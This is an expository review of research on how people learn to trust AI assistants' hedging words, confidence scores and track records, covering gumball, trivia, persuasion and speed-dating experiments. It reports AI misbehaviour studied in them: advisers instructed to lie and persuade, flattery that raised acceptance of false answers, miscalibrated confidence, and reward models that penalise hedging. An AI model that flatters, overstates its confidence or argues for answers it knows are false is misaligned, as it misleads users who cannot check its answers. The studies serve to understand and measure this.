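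Other evidence suggests that people judge an assistant separately on each subject when the stakes differ. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had 20 students use an AI agent, OpenClaw, for five tasks. Trust averaged between 3.85 and 3.95 for three low-stakes tasks, where the agent mostly gave advice, but only 3.10 for drafting an email. The students' wish to approve the agent's work before it went ahead was also much stronger for the email (4.65) than for the other three (2.85 or less). They were responding to the possible consequences of a mistake, since they could evaluate a suggestion but couldn't undo an action. The study did not plant errors, so it can't show whether a failure in one task would have lowered trust in the others.

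In the betting game, a label on the screen told people whether a question was trivia or mathematics. Questions in ordinary use have no such labels, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that real inputs may not fall into distinct types. The woman who found the museum closed has to decide for herself which other answers to doubt. She might check what the assistant tells her about museums, about opening hours in general, or about anything that changes from week to week, such as the time of the last bus.

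## Hedging words over repeated use

An assistant that says "probably" doesn't give users a specific probability to check. With repeated use, they may learn how often it is right when it says "probably", or they may stop noticing the word.

### Learning one speaker's "might" and "probably"

In *I know what you're probably going to say* (2020), the linguists Schuster and Degen studied how people learn a human speaker's habits. Participants saw a child who wanted a gumball of a particular color, such as blue, and a machine too high for her to see into. An adult who could see the machine told her "You might get a blue one", "You'll probably get a blue one" or "You'll get a blue one". Participants could see the machine too, so they knew what chance the adult was describing.

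In a first study, people who had not yet met a particular speaker found "might" and "probably" about equally natural when 60% of the gumballs were the colour the child wanted. The researchers then created two kinds of speaker who differed in which word they used at 60%, and each participant watched 20 short videos of one of them.

| Wanted colour in the machine | 25% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
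| Cautious speaker | – | "might", 10 times | "probably", 5 times | plain answer, 5 times |
| Confident speaker | "might", 5 times | "probably", 10 times | – | plain answer, 5 times |

Afterwards, participants predicted what the same speaker would say about machines with nine mixes. At 60%, those who had watched the cautious speaker expected "might", and those who had watched the confident one expected "probably". They also applied the speaker's habit to mixes they had never seen the speaker describe.

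The cautious speaker had said "might" twice as often as "probably", so participants could have learned only which word that speaker favoured. Schuster and Degen therefore ran the experiment again with ten videos of each word from each speaker. The difference was smaller but still there, so people had learned what probabilities each speaker used each word for.

A third experiment tested whether this changed what the words meant to listeners. After watching the videos, 78 people heard the speaker say each phrase without seeing the machine, and spread ten coins over nine possible machines to show how likely they thought the speaker was to be looking at each one. They took both "might" and "probably" to mean a fuller machine when the cautious speaker said them.

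Bayes' rule can explain why so few examples are enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when 60% of a machine's gumballs are blue, a cautious speaker says "might" 80% of the time and "probably" 20% of the time, and a confident speaker does the reverse. A listener who starts out thinking the two speakers are equally likely is 80% sure she is hearing the cautious one after one "might" about this machine, and 94% sure after two. She then hears "probably" about a machine she can't see, which is equally likely to hold 25%, 60% or 90% blue gumballs. If both speakers always say "might" at 25% and "probably" at 90%, her best estimate of the share of blue gumballs is 85% if the speaker is cautious and 77% if the speaker is confident.

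Schuster and Degen's own model is a fuller version of this. In it, a listener has beliefs about each word's threshold, which is the lowest probability at which the speaker would think the word true, and about how reluctant the speaker is to use the word. For example, suppose a speaker thinks "probably" is true from 75% upwards and "almost certainly" from 95%. Her "probably" suggests something between 75% and 95%, because she would have used the stronger phrase for anything higher. But if she dislikes saying "almost certainly", her "probably" could mean anything from 75% to 100%.

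The researchers compared versions of the model in which listeners learned thresholds, costs, both or neither. The version that learned both fitted the third experiment best, with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.89 for either alone and 0.66 for no learning. On the two earlier experiments, the version that learned only thresholds had an equal or slightly higher R², but a comparison of likelihoods strongly favoured learning both.

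A companion paper, *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions*, reports that listeners can form separate expectations for different speakers. Someone who uses two assistants might therefore learn a different meaning of "probably" for each. People differ in how much they adapt, and *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions* links these differences to how well they update their working memory.

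Every video showed these listeners the actual probability, but a user of an assistant learns only whether each answer was right or wrong. Suppose a user wants to know whether her assistant's "probably" answers are right 60% or 90% of the time. If she considers the two equally likely at first, she would need to check about 10 to 13 of those answers, on average, to be 95% sure which is correct.

### The same phrase from a confident and an unconfident agent

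People have a rough sense of how far to rely on an AI's answer from its phrasing, before they have seen how often the AI is right. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people questions about the capitals of obscure countries, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer. Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
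|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "Undoubtedly it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| Plain answers, on average | 86% |

Each person accounts for four points here, so small differences mean little, but "probable" and "likely" are 44 points apart despite having nearly the same dictionary definition. People mostly agreed at the two ends of the scale but split in the middle, where the rest of what an assistant says could raise or lower their interpretation.

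The prior-interaction experiment in *REL-A.I.*, by mostly the same team, tested for such an effect. Fifty people each played a trivia game with two agents that answered the same 30 geography questions. On 20 questions, both agents used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's". On the other ten, the confident agent expressed certainty and the unconfident agent expressed doubt. The game never showed the answers, so players had to decide from the wording whether to rely on an agent. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up.

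| | Confident agent | Unconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on phrases of certainty | 95.2% | – |
| Reliance on moderate phrases | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Reliance on phrases of doubt | – | 9.6% |
| Competence rating, out of 5 | 3.35 | 2.45 |
| Would play another round with the agent | 74% | 39.8% |

The figures come from the 2024 preprint, whose text gives 49% and 54% for the moderate phrases, also a five-point gap. The version that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025 covers nine studies with 450 participants, and its abstract again lists earlier interactions among the factors that substantially affect reliance.

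Five points is a modest gap, and the evidence for it is weaker than the preprint's t-statistic of 62 would normally indicate. The test has 1,998 degrees of freedom, which matches 1,000 resampled averages for each agent rather than 50 people. Resampling estimates how much an average could vary by chance, and drawing more resamples raises this kind of t-statistic without adding evidence. A gap of 5 and a t of 62 imply that the resampled averages had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If that is a fair measure of the uncertainty in each figure, the gap is only about twice its standard error of roughly 2.5 points. This rough calculation ignores the fact that the same people used both agents, which could make the real uncertainty smaller.

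Reliance on some phrases changed much more than the average. Players relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 20% more often when it came from the unconfident agent, and on "I think it's" 18% more often. Zhou and colleagues also found that reliance increased most for the phrases people trusted least from the confident agent. Part of that pattern is a statistical artifact, because a phrase that people relied on little with the confident agent by chance would automatically show a large increase.

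The direction of the effect fits Schuster and Degen's account. When an agent that often says "I'm certain" says only "I'm pretty sure", the player can infer that it had some reason not to claim certainty. If an agent never claims certainty, "I'm pretty sure" is the strongest answer it gives.

Two assistants can therefore be equally well calibrated and still get different treatment. Suppose that both are right 60% of the time when they say "I'm pretty sure". The first also says "I'm certain" and is right 95% of the time when it does, while the second also says "it could be" and is right 10% of the time when it does. A user who doesn't know how often "I'm pretty sure" answers are right will judge the phrase by comparing it with the others the assistant uses. She will therefore turn down more of the first assistant's "I'm pretty sure" answers, although they are just as good as the second's.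 Under the game's scoring, she should accept all of these answers from both assistants, since they are right more often than not.

Players followed the unconfident agent's moderate phrases more, but they thought it less competent and were less willing to play with it again. The table implies that, over all 30 questions, they relied on the confident agent about 67% of the time and on the unconfident one about 41%. An agent that hedges also gives players fewer chances to score, so a player could reasonably prefer the confident one without believing that it knew more geography.

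In a separate experiment in the preprint, the subject of the question changed how often people relied on moderate phrases by a similar amount. They relied on them 58.5% of the time in mathematics and 59.8% in algebra, but 49.6% in law. *REL-A.I.* doesn't show whether any of these differences grew with use, because it reports one figure for all the questions. Zhou and colleagues deliberately had people encounter several systems in one sitting rather than one system over time.

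### What confident errors do to the hedges around them

*Relying on the Unreliable* follows people over time in three further experiments, each with 25 new people who played 50 rounds with an agent called Marvin under the same scoring. This time, players saw the whole answer and got feedback after each decision. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of players to screen out people who weren't trying, leaving about 20 in each group.

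For the first group, Marvin always expressed certainty when its answer was right and doubt when it was wrong. Among the first 20 answers, the second group saw five wrong ones with phrases such as "I'm sure", and the third group saw five right ones with phrases such as "I'm not certain, but maybe". In the last 30 rounds, Marvin was as well calibrated for both of these groups as for the first.

| Marvin's wording in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
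|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

The first group made good decisions 97% of the time over the whole session. The low early scores in the other two groups are mostly due to the study's design. If half of the first 20 answers were right, someone who accepted every confident answer and looked up every hedged one would have made 15 good decisions out of 20, or 75%, in either group. The overconfident group did about that well while Marvin was misleading them, but they fell short afterwards, when following the same rule would have given them 100%.

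The underconfident group did the reverse. Its players strayed further from the rule at first, probably because some hedged answers kept turning out right, and then followed it almost perfectly. Five hedged right answers had no visible effect after round 20, but five confident errors were still leading people to make fewer good decisions 30 rounds later.

Those decisions went wrong in two ways. The overconfident group accepted 9% of hedged answers, against 3% in the comparison group, even though every hedged answer it saw was wrong. This added only about one mistake per person over the session. The group also rejected some confident answers that were correct. If it still accepted 9% of hedged answers in the last 30 rounds, its score of 86% means that it accepted about 81% of the confident answers, all of which were correct by then. The calibrated group accepted 99% of its confident answers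 in those rounds.

So the confident errors weakened both signals. By the end, the calibrated group accepted confident answers about 98 points more often than hedged ones, while the difference in the overconfident group was about 72 points. The gap also narrowed for the Bayesian user in the earlier calculation, but her trust in hedged answers fell, whereas the overconfident group accepted slightly more of them.

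Research on how people understand speakers they think unreliable offers one possible explanation. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Gibson and colleagues, in which participants heard sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter" and answered questions about what the speaker meant. When the speaker had a strong foreign accent, they more often concluded that the daughter received the candle, giving less weight to the words and more to what usually happens. A player who has caught Marvin being sure of something false may likewise begin to disregard all of his phrasing and go by a hunch about whether Port Vila sounds like a capital.

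The players' caution about confident answers is hard to justify by score. Accepting an answer raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, and two-thirds of Marvin's confident answers were right in the first 20 rounds, rising to 83% by the end of the session. A player who kept a tally would have trusted the confident answers less than before but still accepted every one. However, Marvin's players knew that their pay didn't depend on their score, so a wrong answer may have annoyed them more than a missed point did.

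In the betting game, players' verdicts nearly recovered after the AI made five confident errors, but a wary player could accept an answer and bet less on it. Marvin's players could only accept an answer or look it up, so any caution they felt showed up as refusing a right answer.

The timing of the errors also differed. In the betting game, people saw ten reliable rounds before anything went wrong, while Marvin's errors fell somewhere in the first 20 rounds, when players were still forming their first impression of him. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people form their view of a system early and struggle to correct it if the system was overconfident. The experiment had only about 20 players in each group and no group that met the errors late, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the errors themselves and how much from their timing.

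### Whether hedges wear out

A hedge loses its effect if people accept more hedged answers over time even though the hedges remain just as informative. Marvin's calibrated group can be used to test for this because the wording meant the same thing in every round.

| Calibrated group | Early rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted confident answers | 94% | 99% |
| Accepted hedged answers | 7% | about 1% |

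The gap grew from 87 to 98 points, so the hedges had a larger effect as the session went on. Li and Steyvers's participants also made increasing use of a numerical score over 50 rounds.

This is weak evidence against hedges wearing out, for two reasons. First, the researchers dropped a fifth of the players, and anyone who had stopped reading the hedges would likely have been among them, because they would have accepted wrong answers and scored badly. If hedges had worn out for a few people, the published averages would hardly show it.

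The second is that players had nothing but Marvin's wording to go on. They had little chance of knowing the capital of Vanuatu, and they had to judge in each round whether Marvin was right. The woman who asks when the last bus leaves wants a time and isn't studying whether her assistant says "I think". De Jong's worry about on-screen prompts concerns that kind of inattention, which may take weeks of routine use to develop. A 50-round game that rewards close reading is a poor test for it.

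A better test would hold the accuracy of hedged answers constant, give people a task that doesn't draw attention to the hedges, and compare how much they rely on hedged answers in the first and tenth weeks. It would also need to distinguish people who have stopped noticing hedges from those who have learned that hedges are uninformative, since both ignore them. Asking participants afterwards whether the last answer contained a hedge would help, because people who had learned to discount hedges could still answer, while those who had stopped noticing them would have to guess.

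Learning to ignore hedges could be sensible with a real assistant. *Relying on the Unreliable* also tested nine language models on 284 exam questions, using 49 different prompts, most of which asked the models to express how sure they were. Answers with phrases of certainty were right 53% of the time and answers with phrases of doubt 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Marvin's calibrated wording separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but here the gap was only 21 points. Someone who checked ten answers of each kind would find the hedged ones at least as accurate as the confident ones more than a fifth of the time, and would need to check about 80 of each to detect the difference reliably. The models date from 2023, so the exact rates will have changed in newer ones.

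When not asked for their confidence, the same models used any such phrase in no more than 5% of their answers. Zhou and colleagues trace part of this pattern to training on human preferences. Developers often train a model against a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict which answers people like. The reward model they tested gave plain answers an average score of 4.0, phrases of certainty 0.8 and phrases of doubt −1.9. In the preference data used to train it, human raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, which is consistent with *REL-A.I.*'s finding that players were reluctant to play another round with the unconfident agent.

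If hedges are that rare, people will have little opportunity to tire of them or learn from them. Someone who asked three questions a week of an assistant that marked its confidence in 5% of its answers would see a marked answer about once every seven weeks. Nearly all the other answers would be plain statements, like the museum answer, and participants in the first experiment relied on plain statements almost as often as on phrases of certainty.

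## Learning when the right answer is not revealed

Li and Steyvers showed participants the right answer after every round as they learned to interpret an AI's confidence score. Ordinary users seldom get that feedback. People mostly ask assistants about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting mistakes. Advice about money or diet can take years to prove right or wrong, a job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice, and some questions about history or friendship never get a settled answer.

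*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and four colleagues, reports four experiments on what people learn about an assistant when nobody tells them the right answers. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They varied how often the assistant was right but not how sure it sounded, so the results concern accuracy and don't directly show how people respond to hedges. The results are still relevant to hedging, because a user who can't tell whether an assistant is usually right is unlikely to be able to tell whether its hedged answers are right less often than its plain ones.

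### Five conversations with the answers revealed

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated how sure she was of each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). She then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

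The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations by defending the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how often it changed participants' minds.

The adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. They told participants only that the adviser might not always be correct.

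In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the right answer after each conversation. The table gives the share of conversations in which a participant who had disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer.

| Adviser's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation | Last conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Never right | 56% | 35% | 61% |

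The always-right adviser was 24 points more persuasive than the never-right one in the first conversation, when neither had a record, so that gap can't reflect learning. It may be chance, or false answers may be harder to defend. By the fourth conversation the gap was 60 points, so people had learned a good deal from three revealed answers. Each figure in the first two columns is based on only about 20 people, because the adviser disagreed with participants in just half of those conversations.

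The last column is higher for the two worse advisers because the researchers ended with a question that each person was very unsure of. Average confidence in that answer was 21%, compared with 91% for the other four answers, on a scale where 0% meant a pure guess. The researchers estimate that people this unsure would switch answers by chance about 40% of the time. Participants who had just watched the adviser fail four times in a row still switched 61% of the time, although they later rated its reliability only 2.5 out of 7.

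A perfect record also made the adviser's false claims more effective. When an adviser that had always been right before defended a wrong answer in the last conversation, 96% of participants accepted it. Across all three groups, participants were right about the last question 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

### The same conversations without the answers

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other students but never showed them the right answers. In the last conversation, the adviser changed minds 90% of the time if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had never been right. Persuasion didn't change systematically over the first four conversations either. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real advantage of up to about 14 points for the always-right adviser over the never-right one, but there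 was no sign of one in the results.

Participants were faintly aware that the advisers differed in accuracy, but this did not change what they did. When asked to rate from 1 to 7 how often the adviser had been wrong, they gave the always-right adviser 3.0 and the other two 4.0 each.

The two experiments took place at different times with different students, so in Experiment 3 the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to see the answers or not. To make persuasion harder, they also ended with the question that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always defended the wrong answer. Instead of a conversation, half of the participants got a one-line hint that named an answer.

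| What participants got | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had never been right |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

The paper's abstract quotes the first two rows without saying that they come only from Experiment 3. The 67% is the share of people in this experiment who let the adviser talk them out of a right answer they had been almost certain of, though the abstract presents it as trust in a helpful assistant. Seeing the right answers taught people that the adviser was reliable, which made them more vulnerable when it stopped being reliable. When people did not see the answers, the 10-point difference in favour of the never-right adviser could easily be due to chance.

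Hints changed fewer minds than conversations, but both were more persuasive when the adviser had a good record. On the main measure, the benefit of a good record was not detectably larger in conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have learned how reliable the adviser was, as they would with a weather vane, and that conversation was also persuasive in itself. A secondary measure, the change in people's confidence, gave some sign that the record mattered more in conversation.

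Even without being told the right answers, people in the first four conversations of Experiment 3 accepted the adviser's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. But those who had held out against a series of false arguments were no more sceptical by the last conversation. The researchers think these people may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

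This resistance also depended on people already being confident in their own answer. In pooled data from all four experiments, true answers were about 17 points more persuasive than false ones to people who were 90% sure, but about one point more persuasive to people who were 50% sure. Someone who asks an assistant a question because she doesn't know the answer is closer to the second group.

The researchers also used a language model to label 3,563 of the conversations for 14 features that might predict persuasion, such as mathematical argument or appeals to authority. Only flattery and misleading statements predicted it when they controlled for the other features. If the adviser flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that she would accept its answer were about 2.5 times as high. The study did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. Participants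 who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant to persuasion, but those who claimed expertise in the subject were not.

### Why agreement reveals so little

Participants in the Jones experiments could not judge an adviser by how often it agreed with answers they were sure of, as Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had. For each participant, the researchers chose four opening questions she felt sure of, two of which she had answered correctly and two incorrectly. Every adviser agreed with her on two and disagreed on two, so the adviser that was always right agreed with her as often as the one that was never right. She could tell them apart only by the quality of their arguments.

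In ordinary use, a better assistant would agree with her more often, but by the agreement formula given earlier, agreement is a weak sign of quality when she is nearly guessing. If she is right 55% of the time on two-choice questions, her assistant is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree 54% of the time. An assistant that flipped a coin would agree with her 50% of the time.

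She would need about 1,200 questions to tell 54% from 50%, using the usual standard in psychology of a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At three questions a week, that would take nearly eight years.

| How often she is right unaided | Agreement with the 90% assistant | Agreement with the coin-flipper | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 50% | 1,200 |
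| 60% | 58% | 50% | 300 |
| 70% | 66% | 50% | 75 |
| 80% | 74% | 50% | 30 |
| She is told the right answer | 90% | 50% | 12 |

A user who is right 55% of the time and isn't told the answers needs about 100 times as many questions as someone who is told them. It is also easier to tell the 90% assistant from a coin than from an assistant that is right 70% of the time, which would take the same user about 4,900 questions.

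Jones's participants could hardly have judged an adviser's accuracy by how often it agreed with them. They answered 49% of the 30 questions correctly, so an adviser that was always wrong would have agreed with them slightly more often than one that was always right. Counting only the answers they felt sure of wouldn't have helped much, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

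An assistant that tends to agree with the user makes this problem worse. Suppose the coin-flipping assistant repeats the user's answer one time in ten. It now agrees with her 55% of the time, more often than the assistant that is right 90% of the time, and she will come to prefer it. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Lu and Yin in which people who had little information about a model's performance judged its accuracy by how often it agreed with them.

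Two-choice questions are the hardest case, however, because two people who are both wrong must give the same answer. When a question has many possible answers, wrong answers rarely match, so agreement is a much better sign that both are right. The user who is right 55% of the time would then agree with an assistant that is right 90% of the time on about half the questions, and with one that is right half the time on only 28%. She could tell them apart after about 35 questions. But she would need her own answer to each one, and she often asks the assistant because she has none.

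This may partly explain why people did better in an older experiment. Jones and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people when historical events took place and gave them advisers' estimates. Participants learned which advisers were good without seeing the right dates. An adviser who dates the signing of the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously wrong, and one who gives a range of several centuries is clearly guessing. People choosing between two answers get neither clue, and a fluent argument can make a poor answer look better than it is.

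### AI advisers and human advisers

In Experiment 4, 263 adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. The adviser was right either every time or half the time, and everyone saw the right answers. The human advisers had the same instructions to persuade as GPT-5 and defended answers that the researchers had assigned at random.

Participants ended up agreeing with the AI adviser 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. These averages include conversations in which the adviser already agreed with them. In first conversations where participant and adviser disagreed, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 50% of the time.

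| Share persuaded in the last conversation | Perfect record | Half-right record |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | 90% | 55% |
| Human adviser | 51% | 45% |

A perfect record therefore helped the AI adviser a great deal and made no detectable difference to the human one. People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so treat its record as a better guide to its future answers. But the AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers', and 94% of its partners guessed correctly that it was an AI. Human advisers defending a true answer made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest was less than a mile high. Participants who later learned that such an adviser had been right may have attributed it to luck. Because advisers with identical records wrote such different messages, the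 experiment can't show whether people weigh a person's record and a machine's record differently.

The AI's 83% in the first conversation is high for an adviser that participants knew nothing about. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start wary and defer to the assistant once it had proved itself. They conclude that trust in language models starts high and "is lost rather than gained". Experiment 2 fits this description, since reliance was close to 90% after four conversations whether or not the adviser deserved it. People who never saw an error confirmed had no occasion to lower their opinion of the adviser.

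Reliance did sometimes rise. The 83% baseline comes mostly from conversations in which the adviser defended a true answer, whereas half of its answers in the last conversation were false. The first conversation with the half-right AI is a fairer baseline, because the AI was equally likely to defend a true or a false answer, and it persuaded 74% of people. From that level, reliance rose to 90% after a perfect record and fell to 55% after a half-right one. The researchers made this comparison post hoc, and the rise was no longer statistically significant against a broader baseline. When three-quarters of people defer at the outset, reliance has little room to grow.

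All the evidence that people fail to learn without the answers comes from undergraduates at a single American university. Experiment 4 sampled a wider range of adults, but every group in it received the answers. None of the participants earned anything for being right. They also had only five conversations, in one sitting, while real users may have hundreds over several years and may catch some errors.

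The researchers also instructed the model to try to win, which favored leaving out doubts that might have exposed a wrong answer. A real assistant that hedged when it was unsure would give users a clue that these advisers did not. On the other hand, the experiments compared an adviser that was always right with one that never was, the largest possible difference in accuracy. If people couldn't detect that difference, they are unlikely to notice in five conversations that an assistant is right 80% of the time rather than 90%.

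### Misstated confidence that few people noticed

A confidence score gives the user a clue, but she still has to find out whether the score is accurate. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can do so. It is another version of the paper cited earlier, in which fewer than a third of people noticed that their AI misstated its confidence.

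In the first experiment, 126 people looked at photographs and judged whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's answer with a confidence score and could change their own. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants did ten practice rounds, rated the AI, and did 30 more rounds. They never saw the right answers.

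It is not surprising that few participants noticed, given what they saw. They could compare the AI only with their own guesses, and people working alone on these photographs were right 65% of the time. Even if they had seen the answers, they would have learned little from ten rounds, because an AI that is right 80% of the time gets seven or fewer out of ten about a third of the time. Detecting the difference between 70% and 80% to the usual statistical standard takes about 140 rounds. Tenney's "presumption of calibration" would explain why most participants took the score at face value. All three groups rated their trust in the AI similarly.

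In the second experiment, another 126 people did the same task, but first the researchers told each of them whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also revealed the right answer after each practice round and the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. This time 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 76% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident.

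| AI's average stated confidence (accuracy always 70%) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted its advice, told nothing | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Adopted its advice, told about its calibration | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy from advice, told nothing | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in accuracy from advice, told about its calibration | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

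Knowing that the AI was miscalibrated hardly helped anyone. People warned about the overconfident AI accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. They rated its overall capability lower, at 4.2 on average instead of 5.2. They also rated its predictions lower, although its accuracy had not changed and they had just seen that accuracy.

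An ideal user would have subtracted ten points from each of the overconfident AI's scores and then treated it like the well-calibrated AI, whose advice people adopted 59% of the time. People with the overconfident AI adopted 46%. The warning may explain part of the shortfall, because its example was an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That gap of 20 points is twice the real one. Subtracting 20 points from an 80% score leaves 60%, and the uninformed group that saw scores averaging 60% adopted only 40% of the advice.

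The results for the underconfident AI are harder to explain this way. The researchers had in effect told its users that it was more accurate than its stated confidence implied, which is a reason to accept more of its advice. Yet these users adopted its advice 45% of the time, which was not reliably more often than the uninformed group, and they trusted its predictions less than users of the well-calibrated AI trusted theirs. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, and see overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill. A simpler possibility is that people who hear that an AI's stated confidence is wrong wonder what else it gets wrong.

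These comparisons between the two experiments are less reliable than those within each, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the experiments. The second experiment also combined a warning with revealed answers, so we can't tell which lowered trust. Revealed answers alone seem unlikely to have lowered it, since they left trust in the well-calibrated AI almost unchanged.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a larger loss from miscalibration. When 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI's help, well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%, and miscalibrated scores by only 2%.

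### Outcomes and explanations compared

If people can't judge an assistant by its answers, an explanation of how it reached them might help. Ahn and colleagues compared giving people explanations with showing them the outcomes. Knowledge at Wharton, the online magazine of the business school where two of the researchers worked, reported the results as evidence that outcomes drive trust more than explanations do.

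The researchers ran the same experiment twice, with 1,511 people in total. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each would want a second date. They then went through the same couples again, saw an AI model's estimate for each, and could revise their own. The model classified about 79% of new couples correctly and was on average more accurate than the participants.

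Some participants saw no explanation, some saw a chart of the facts that most influenced the model's predictions overall, and some saw a chart of the facts that most influenced its prediction for the couple they were judging. Half of each group learned, after each revised estimate, whether the couple had gone on a second date.

Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice, or how far people moved towards the model's estimate. Seeing the outcomes raised reliance by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations of either kind raised it by about half as much or less, and in most comparisons the effect could have been due to chance. Participants hadn't found the charts hard to follow. Explanations also didn't make outcome feedback more or less effective.

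Seeing outcomes raised reliance on the dating model but lowered it on the poor advisers in the Jones experiments. These results are compatible because, judged by their records, the dating model deserved more reliance than people gave it at first, and the advisers that kept defending false answers deserved less.

Although outcome feedback made people rely on the model more, it reduced their errors only slightly in the first experiment and not detectably in the second. Part of the reason is that feedback made people more likely to go beyond the model's estimate, which they did in 21% of cases with feedback and 8% without. For example, someone who had guessed 25% and saw a model estimate of 50% might jump to 75%. People also moved away from the model's estimate more often with feedback, in about 7% of cases compared with about 3%.

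People moved away from the model mainly after its advice had made their estimates worse. Suppose a man gives a couple a 40% chance of meeting again, then raises his estimate to 60% after seeing the model's estimate of 70%. If the couple never meet again, his first estimate was closer. After experiences like this, participants who saw the outcomes relied less on the model for the next couple, and their errors grew. Participants who didn't see the outcomes showed no such reaction, since they couldn't know that the advice had hurt their accuracy.

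Knowledge at Wharton describes this as distrusting an AI "if it failed even once", which overstates the data. Ahn and colleagues found in exploratory analyses that reliance on the model dropped on average when people judged the next couple, but over the whole session it tended to grow. A single outcome was a poor reason even for a temporary drop, because one couple's outcome can't show whether an estimate of 70% was bad.

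## Apologies, explanations and other attempts to restore trust

After the confident errors in the betting game, the system went back to giving good answers, and nothing on the screen mentioned what had gone wrong. An assistant can also respond to a mistake directly. Suppose the woman who found the museum closed complains to hers. These invented replies show the main options:

| Act | Possible reply |
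|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I sent you there on the wrong day." |
| Explanation | "I was using the summer timetable." |
| Denial | "My answer was correct. The museum must have changed its hours." |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time." |
| Correction | "The museum is closed on Mondays and opens on Tuesday at ten." |
| Announcement of an update | "A newer model now answers your questions." |
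| Change in stated confidence | "I think the gallery opens at ten, but check first." |

An apology can succeed in two senses. Trust can return to its old level, or it can come to match how often the assistant is right. In the earlier calculation, the user expected 90% of confident answers to be right before the error and 80% after it. If the true figure is 90%, an apology that takes her back to 90% achieves both. If the true figure is 80%, her lower expectation was correct, and the same apology makes it wrong. With the costs used earlier, £5 to check an answer and £40 for a wrong one, she would stop checking and lose an average of £3 more per question.

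### One message after a bad run

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, compared four ways an AI might try to restore trust with saying nothing. They recruited 300 people online and had half of them judge an AI's identifications of shapes and the other half judge its identifications of animals. Half of the items were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, so participants could see at once whether the AI was right. The rest were unfamiliar, such as a ptarmigan or an invented shape called a "Scleratice", so participants could not judge the answer themselves. In the paper's example, the AI answers, "I am certain this animal is a Kakapo." Participants were not told the right answers.

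Each person saw three blocks of ten items. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time in the first block, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. Before the third block, participants read an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, an announcement of an update to the AI's model, or nothing. Each group had 30 people for each task.

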